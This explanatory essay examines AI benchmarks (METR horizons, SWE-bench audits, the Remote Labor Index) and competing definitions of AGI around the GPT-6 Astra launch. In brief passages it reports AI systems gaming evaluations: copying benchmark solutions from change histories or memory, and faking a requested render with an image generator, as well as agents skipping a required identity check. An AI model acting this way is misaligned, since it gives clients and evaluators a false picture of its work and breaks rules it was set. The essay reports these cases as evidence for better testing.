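METR's time horizons at least make the required success rate explicit. METR estimates how long each of more than 100 software tasks takes a human expert, then fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is where it reaches 80. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives both from METR's data file:

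| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon means that it fails half the time on tasks of that length. Even on 70-minute tasks it fails one time in five, which is far too often for most work that nobody will check.

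METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the fitted curves gives 99 per cent horizons of about 46 seconds for Opus 4.5 and about 19 seconds for Opus 4.6, but these estimates are far too uncertain to show that the newer model is worse at dependable work. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since those at 50 and 80 per cent have done so.

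The newest 50 per cent horizons are also unreliable because the tasks are too short to measure them well. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Once a model passes nearly all the tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond the longest ones to find where it falls to 50 per cent, and a few results can change the estimate greatly. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

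METR also warns against treating a horizon as a measure of professional work. The people it timed were new to each project, and its tasks have clear goals that software can score. In most jobs, people rely on what they already know about a project, and software can't score the result.

### Coding tests with broken questions

SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the best-known test of AI coding, contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model gets the code and a description of the problem, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Epoch AI once estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems were flawed.

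OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a higher figure. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

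The 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems, about 82 of the full 500, which OpenAI chose because a model had struggled with them. Even if all the other problems were sound, a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent, which left little room to measure further progress.

Other flaws pushed scores up. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce fixes or details of the problems from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled release notes that named a setting the hidden tests required.

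OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated process with human supervision found 200 broken tasks out of 731, while human reviewers found 249. OpenAI estimated that roughly 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable.

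The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of those, because the sound tasks make up only 70 per cent of the test. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

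### Code that passes and code that people accept

A fix can pass sound tests and still be unwanted. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 fixes written by five AI models and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. Most of the AI fixes had passed the automated tests.

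Maintainers approved only 68 per cent of the human fixes. METR therefore treated a 68 per cent approval rate as a score of 100, so a model with a 34 per cent approval rate would score 50. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader.

Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A user who only needs the program to run could rely on that second group, at least until someone has to change the code.

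METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't do better. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. The study covers only three projects, and the newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but this mostly disappeared when it counted only the models that were the best of their time.

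Maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that their own projects had once accepted, so whether people accept a piece of work depends partly on who reviews it and when. Anyone who defines AGI by whether users accept its work therefore needs to check that acceptance for consistency, just as they would check a benchmark.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index uses human evaluators instead of hidden tests. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed professionally, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. For each project, three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it.

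When the index launched in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent. The leaderboard doesn't yet include GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the improvement came from the set-up. The early agents could spend up to $30 on each project, while Fable 5 could usually spend $150 and the other two new models $50. The new agents also had a second agent that criticized their work until it approved the work or the money ran out. These are reasonable ways to find out what a model can do, but they make it hard to tell how much the models themselves improved.

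The index shows that scores on different kinds of work can be far apart. SWE-bench Pro scores had reached 80 per cent, but no model could satisfy a client on even one freelance project in six. METR's approach doesn't transfer to these projects either, because success didn't fall as the work took people longer. Models quickly finished some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

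An average of 15.8 per cent is also a poor guide to whether a particular client's project will succeed. When the index launched, most successes were in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, so a client who wanted a sound effect had a much better chance than one who wanted a building designed.

A high score also wouldn't mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to track real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. For example, the index excludes projects that require talking to the client, although finding out what a client wants can be the hardest part of the work.

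### More code, few more releases

Another way to judge AI coding tools is by how much finished software people produce with them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of changes people saved by 40 per cent. The total increase was 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents.

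The gains shrank as the work got closer to users. Saved changes increased by 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. App stores received somewhat more new apps, but MIT Sloan reports no matching rise in downloads or reviews.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with the idea of a weak link. AI speeds up the coding, but people still have to do other parts of the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard economic formula with this elasticity and equal weight on each kind of effort, multiplying the AI's contribution by 2.8 raises output by only 24 per cent if people do no more than before. Even an unlimited amount of AI effort would raise it by only 26 per cent. (The equal weights are only for illustration.)

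This is good evidence that skill at coding tasks doesn't translate directly into finished products, but weaker evidence that the code is undependable. Developers may have been slow to release software because they had to check the AI's code, but they may also have been deciding what to build or waiting for colleagues. People also have limited time for new apps, however well the apps work.

### What better tests can do

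The evidence is strongly against relying on current scores to predict unsupervised work. Nearly all of it comes from better tests, such as METR's blind review, the Remote Labor Index, and Rabanser and colleagues' repeated runs, so it isn't evidence against testing itself. The SWE-bench audits likewise compared one kind of grading with a more careful kind.

Tests can also be repaired. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues compared results with and without those tasks. Removing them raised the models' accuracy and made the models look much less overconfident, because the old answer key had marked correct answers wrong even when the models were rightly sure of them. OpenAI thinks AI now makes such flaws easier to find, since agents can run the tests and inspect failed attempts. For new tests, it favours tasks written for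 the purpose by experienced developers over problems taken from public code.

Repeated runs can measure consistency, but only if there are many of them. A system that succeeds at a task 90 per cent of the time still has a 59 per cent chance of passing five runs in a row. Rabanser and colleagues also want tests to generate new versions of each task, with different wording, data formats and faults, and want testers to repeat the tests as conditions change. A company could then require a minimum level of consistency before letting an agent act without approval, much as regulators certify aircraft.

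Tests built from real work are more valid, but someone has to grade the work. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match people's verdicts on earlier models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.3 from the human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8 per cent, compared with 8.3. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a test graded by AI can show which model is better, but not whether either is good enough.

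Careful tests also catch failures that satisfied users would miss. In one freelance project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and produce a realistic picture from its 3D model. It made the picture with an image generator instead, and the 3D model was misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might have been delighted. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model search the full record of each τ-bench conversation for broken rules, including the airline's requirement to verify a customer's identity. A customer who gets the right booking has no reason to complain about a skipped identity check, but the airline does. People in the Wharton experiments accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers, which the experimenters could detect only because they had an answer key.

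Defenders of reliance-based definitions can rightly reply that a test covers only the tasks its designers thought of, while users keep bringing new ones. Firms should therefore test a system on their own work before leaving it unsupervised. Very rare disasters are even harder to rule out by testing. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, and no benchmark of a few hundred tasks could show that an AI system meets such a standard.

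## Who declares AGI, and how one system fares under each definition

On 3 September 2026, at the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it wasn't unreasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. AGI Society quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there." When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report reproduced in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

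Brockman was more tentative in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He thought the model that crossed most people's threshold might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, but it hadn't worked out like that at all.

Jensen Huang was less cautious. On 6 September he wrote that "AGI has arrived", which The Next Web (2026) called the flattest statement yet from a chief executive of his standing, about a product he didn't build. He had made a similar claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang said AGI in that sense had already been achieved, and pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the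 company to stay that valuable. In August, according to TechSpot, he called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. By his March claim, AGI existed before September, so Astra can't have brought it unless he had since changed his definition.

Gary Marcus complained within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat" (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). Fortune (2026) noted that he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, since OpenAI had trained Astra on NVIDIA's chips. Marcus has his own list of ten criteria, and by his count Astra met one or two.

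### What Astra has shown

In its comparison, AGI Society judges Astra against tests researchers have proposed since Turing. Some of these tests have never been run on Astra. The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain.

For the newer tests, many of the figures come from OpenAI:

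| Test | What Astra had to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematical problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automate workflows with several steps | 41.4% |

The scores suggest that Astra is much closer to perfect at research-level mathematics than at office work, the reverse of most people, though they aren't directly comparable because some tests are harder than others. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra took about 40 minutes for each OSWorld task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim of AGI.

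Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His objection is about breadth, so more high scores on difficult tests wouldn't answer it.

### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus's list comes from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set ten tasks and agreed that success at eight by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They expected ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks and experts to manage two more, while the last four would stretch the most capable people alive. Taking the list in order gives these groups:

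| Who might manage it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
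| The most capable people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make discoveries worthy of a Nobel; translate mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

A system that did everything in the first two groups would score six, short of the eight required. It would also need to do two of the last four tasks, and hardly any human could do that. One reader of the bet objected that these tasks verge on superintelligence. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the business research and advisory firm Forrester, makes the same objection.

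The objection is fair if the list is a definition, but Marcus and Brundage offered it only as evidence. They didn't say that a system that fails lacks generality. Somebody can be a scientist without winning a Nobel Prize, and Astra could likewise be AGI despite scoring only one or two out of ten.

Forrester also accuses Marcus of shifting the debate by helping to develop the ten-ability definition of Hendrycks and colleagues and then turning to the tasks in his bet. However, the bet is about ten months older than that definition, so he didn't write it to keep Astra out. His standards have changed over a longer period. Marcus (2022) drafted a $100,000 bet on Elon Musk's predictions, for which he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis compiled five tasks. An AI had to manage three of them. The pass mark has since risen from three in five to four in five. But Marcus and Brundage left out physical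 tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which makes their test easier for a system with no body.

Marcus's count is also only his estimate. The ARC-AGI-3 games resemble the video-game task, though they are much smaller than most commercial games. OpenAI says Astra formalized the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, which is close to the last task, but a later clarification of the bet suggests a test of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, with no failures allowed. For the legal-brief task, Live Science reports that OpenAI's launch announcement quoted a legal AI company praising how Astra examines documents. A customer's praise doesn't show how often Astra invents cases.

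The rules of the bet are generous in other ways. For each task, judges may allow about $1 million of computing, ten weeks of one person's effort, and some tailoring of the system, so an ordinary user's failure with Astra wouldn't prove that it can't do the task under those rules. The bet also covers AI systems in general, so if the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, Brundage could claim it as a Nobel-level discovery even though Astra didn't produce it.

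### Astra under each definition

Forrester reaches the opposite verdict from Marcus, placing Astra at "competent", the first of its four stages of AGI. It set out those stages in August 2025, when it defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. Astra built tools by writing its own software libraries while playing the ARC games. It also learned from its mistakes within a session, though Forrester says the learning "dies with the run". It is weak at collaborating.

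This is a real test written in advance, which Huang didn't offer. But Forrester's first stage requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain under close supervision". Most people would call that a supervised narrow system. Someone could agree with Forrester about everything Astra can do and still reasonably say that reaching the first stage towards AGI doesn't make it AGI.

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Evidence | What is missing |
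|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues' "Competent" level | Possibly | Strong results in mathematics and computer use | A comparison with skilled adults on most mental tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score of 100 | Almost certainly not | GPT-5 scored 0 for storing memories, and Astra's learning in the ARC games ended with the session | An official score |
| Chollet's efficient learning of any human skill | Not shown | With the adapter, fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Evidence from less orderly tasks |
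| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not shown | One or two, by Marcus's estimate | A ruling from the judges |
| Chen and colleagues' inference from performance | Yes | They had already accepted weaker models | Nothing, if you accept the inference |
| The Subasioglus' five design features | Unknown | OpenAI won't discuss Astra's architecture | A description of the design |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | 59.3% on office tasks and 41.4% on workflows | Human results on the same tasks, and a list of valuable work |
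| Flint's "people stop auditing" | Not shown | In July, before Astra, American workers used 6% of AI outputs unchanged | Records of how people check Astra's work |
| Warranted reliance | Not across most work | The same office and workflow scores | Error rates for particular jobs |
| Forrester's first stage | Yes | Tool-building, and learning within a session | Outside confirmation |

The system clearly meets two of the ten definitions, but that count doesn't settle whether the system is AGI, because anyone could change it by adding lenient definitions or splitting a strict one in two.

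The entry for the Subasioglus shows a practical weakness in their approach, since a company can keep a system's design secret. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman said OpenAI wasn't discussing Astra's internal details.

That interview also gives an example of engineers putting off reading a model's work. OpenAI was designing a chip called Jalapeño, and a month before a deadline, one of its models had produced some optimizations that the engineers knew were correct but hadn't read closely. Instead of spending the month studying them, the engineers used the model to get more, and read the work afterwards. They found that the model had made several improvements that were already on their list but that they would never have got round to.

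OpenAI had written its hardware designs so that they could be verified, which is why the engineers could be confident without reading them. They had replaced one kind of checking with another, so the fact that they hadn't read the work isn't evidence for Flint. Brockman considers human oversight and control of AI essential, "and to maintain forever", so he must be using a different definition from Flint's when he says that the AGI era has begun.

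### Which disagreements are about facts

When two people disagree about whether Astra is AGI, each can predict how it would do on a new test. If their predictions differ, they disagree about a fact that the test can check. If they predict the same result and still disagree, they are arguing about the definition.

Whether Walsh has to eat his hat depends on a fact. Marcus's count of one or two tasks is also a factual claim, and Brundage might look at the same list and expect four. How often Astra makes mistakes in a particular firm's invoices is a factual question too, and its answer is much more useful to the firm.

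Memory is a clear case of the other kind. Brockman considers it a detail whether a system stores memories inside the model or writes them in a scratchpad, as long as it learns and adapts to its user. He is surprised by how well scratchpads have worked, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would call some of them workarounds. Both sides could agree on exactly what Astra will remember next Tuesday, and how, and still disagree about whether it has long-term memory. Forrester accepts that Astra's learning ends with the session and still gives it a pass. On the ten-ability test, the same limitation would lower its score by up to 10 points out of 100.

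Applying OpenAI's charter involves factual questions, such as whether Astra outperforms accountants at accounting. It also involves deciding which work counts as economically valuable, which is not a purely factual question, Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age. Wages and regulation affect what work is worth, and she asks why economic value should define general intelligence at all, when it leaves out care and ethical judgement.

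Johnson doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. This seems a better reason for declining to answer than for saying no, since an unstable definition can't show that Astra isn't AGI either.

### The contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a commercial reason to decide what counted as AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause through OpenAI's announcements. In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. Under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived.

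Willison points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition than the charter's "most economically valuable work". In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had defined AGI in an undisclosed agreement the year before. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

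The threshold is less precise than it sounds, because the agreement referred to the *ability* to generate the profits. Somebody would have had to forecast what a system could earn, and the two companies had opposing incentives in making that forecast. The threshold also had little to do with general intelligence. A system that designed one extremely profitable drug after another could meet it without being able to write a decent letter.

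In October 2025 the companies added a referee. Under the terms published by OpenAI (2025), an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. A good deal depended on its verdict:

- OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service, Azure.
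- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whatever the panel decided.

OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a declaration and Microsoft stood to lose, so a panel was sensible. But the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it couldn't have checked an AGI that OpenAI built and didn't declare. The announcement also didn't name the experts or give them a public definition to apply. In February 2026 the companies said that "the contractual definition of AGI" hadn't changed, so one existed, but that statement didn't include it either.

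On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took this to mean that the clause no longer applied, and Brockman's remark in September confirms it.

Brockman made that remark a little over four months later. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI has nothing to lose by using it. The timing fits this explanation, but also the simpler one that Astra is much better than the models OpenAI had in April. Either way, the end of the clause makes the claim weaker evidence. If the clause were still in force, OpenAI would have to defend a formal declaration before a panel, whereas nobody has to check Brockman's statement that "we're there".

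### Who wrote the definition and who gains from it

The panel dealt with one contract. Governments, investors and the public have no equivalent panel, and Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure they could use, the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI). It is a way to assess how well each definition would work as a public standard and who would control it, but it doesn't determine which definition is correct.

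The first part grades a definition on five questions:

1. Can people turn it into a test and agree on the result?
2. Does it require breadth, across areas chosen before anyone sees how the system performs?
3. Does it say whether the system must set its own goals?
4. Does it say exactly what standard or group of people to compare the system with?
5. Will the same rule mean the same thing in a few years?

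| Type of definition | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| The ten-ability test | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's definition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

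Aguilera Briones doesn't add the grades up, because a total would hide the differences. No definition gets the top grade for stability. ARC Prize, for example, announced and explained its move to a second version, but scores on the two versions can't be compared.

Aguilera Briones applies the framework to a common argument, that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the first type of definition could support this argument. The phrase "well-educated adult" is misleading here because it also appears in the ten-ability test, which requires a system to match the adult in all ten abilities, not just outperform the adult at selected tasks.

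The paper doesn't grade reliance-based definitions. Flint's would probably score badly because it leaves so much unspecified, including whether the system must act by itself. The stricter version, which lists 50 occupations, would do better on the first two questions.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and graded them alone, and says that others still need to test whether they would give the same grades. Aguilera Briones also assumes that the purpose is to reach a public verdict. A regulator who wanted early warning of danger might prefer a looser definition, even if it caused some false alarms.

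The second part of the framework is an ungraded audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system qualifies, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the result, and who may revise the rule. The table applies most of these questions to the people who have been arguing about Astra, and to Flint.

| Who | Likely interest | Who certifies? | Who can revise? |
|---|---|---|---|
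| OpenAI, with its charter | Investment and customers | OpenAI, now that the panel has gone | OpenAI |
| Huang | Sales of NVIDIA's chips | Huang, without a stated test | There is no definition to revise |
| Flint, at NFX | Start-ups to invest in | Anyone who can observe users | Flint |
| ARC Prize | Continued demand for its tests | ARC Prize | ARC Prize, in public versions |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Influence on the field | Whoever grades the tasks | The researchers, though not the older theory behind it |
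| Marcus and Brundage | Reputation | Judges acceptable to both | The two of them, with judges deciding details |
| Forrester | Sales of research and advice | Forrester | Forrester |

Everyone in the table, including the critics, has a stake in whether AGI is declared. Marcus describes himself as a noted sceptic of generative AI and has written books on the subject, so he would lose some standing if the technology turned out to be general. ARC Prize gets attention when a model does well, but it also needs people to believe there is something left to measure. Its co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence for AGI wasn't there yet, which is probably true but also serves his interests.

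Walsh agrees with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AGI is an "irrelevant marketing term", but adds that it isn't so meaningless to a company that needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money. Aguilera Briones notes that definitions based on economic value suit both companies trying to raise capital, which can say that AGI is close, and companies trying to avoid regulation, which can say that it is far off. The same company can make both claims to different audiences.

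None of this makes a definition false. A tyre company that recommends replacing tyres when the tread is 3 millimetres deep may be hoping to sell more tyres, which is a reason to ask why it chose 3 millimetres and not 2. But you can still measure your tread, and you'll get the same answer whatever you think of the company. Similarly, if Huang had named a test and Astra had passed it, his chip sales wouldn't have changed the score.

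The interests of whoever declares AGI matter more when a definition leaves more to judgement. Counting the moves in a game doesn't require trusting ARC Prize's motives, though people might want to know why it chose those games. Deciding whether a novel is worthy of a Pulitzer does require judgement, and it would be unwise to leave that to Marcus or Brundage. Their bet handles this well because they want opposite results and have to agree on the judges. Both have also promised to donate the same amount whoever wins, so the outcome decides only which charity gets it. Theirs is the only arrangement in the table in which neither side can declare victory by itself.

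Aguilera Briones uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for a government's ability to challenge, certify and revise a definition of AGI through institutions that answer to the public. A country that writes a foreign laboratory's definition into law may keep it long after changing suppliers. Moving the decision from a foreign company to an unaccountable ministry would only change who controls the definition. A government could reasonably adopt somebody else's definition if it can audit the definition, help revise it, and abandon it when it stops serving the public.

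### Whether to drop the term

Another response is to stop using the term. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AGI isn't a useful milestone, and Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have argued against making it the main goal of AI research. Aguilera Briones describes a similar position, that people disagree about AGI because they disagree about which abilities and futures are worth building towards. More precise wording wouldn't remove that disagreement, and using a single word makes it easier to overlook.

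The results for Astra support dropping the term "AGI". Anyone who has read the table's ten rows already knows what Astra can do, what it probably can't, and what nobody has tested. Telling them whether it is AGI would add nothing. A hospital that wants to use Astra needs to know its error rate on scans, and a worker who fears for her job needs to know which parts of that job Astra can do and at what price.

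Altman seems to agree. He said on a podcast that declaring AGI would have no significance, and that people at OpenAI talk more about a continuous ramp of superintelligence. But replacing "AGI" with "superintelligence" does little good, because the new term is vaguer and has the same problems. People would have to ask whose intelligence a system must exceed, at which tasks and by how much, and companies would have just as much reason to announce it early.

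Forrester thinks the label is useful because it makes people plan. It advises companies to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard instead of "frontier model", and then ask what they would do differently if independent AGI appeared next year. That is a good question, but companies could ask it without the label: what would they do if software could work for a week without supervision?

The better defence is that a vague term can still indicate a direction. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI with driving to the Bay Area. Someone setting out from the other side of the country can head west without knowing exactly where the Bay Area begins. Goertzel and his colleagues used the term in much this way when they contrasted it with narrow AI. They could tell which projects were moving towards AGI without agreeing on what would count as reaching it.

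The comparison also explains why the argument has become so much worse. A rough direction is enough while the destination is far away, but Brockman and Huang say we have arrived, and checking that requires knowing where the boundary is. Researchers can keep using "AGI" to name a direction, as long as they don't also use it to announce an arrival. A contract or a law needs a more precise definition. Microsoft and OpenAI had one in their contract, which they never made public, and they eventually preferred to use a date.
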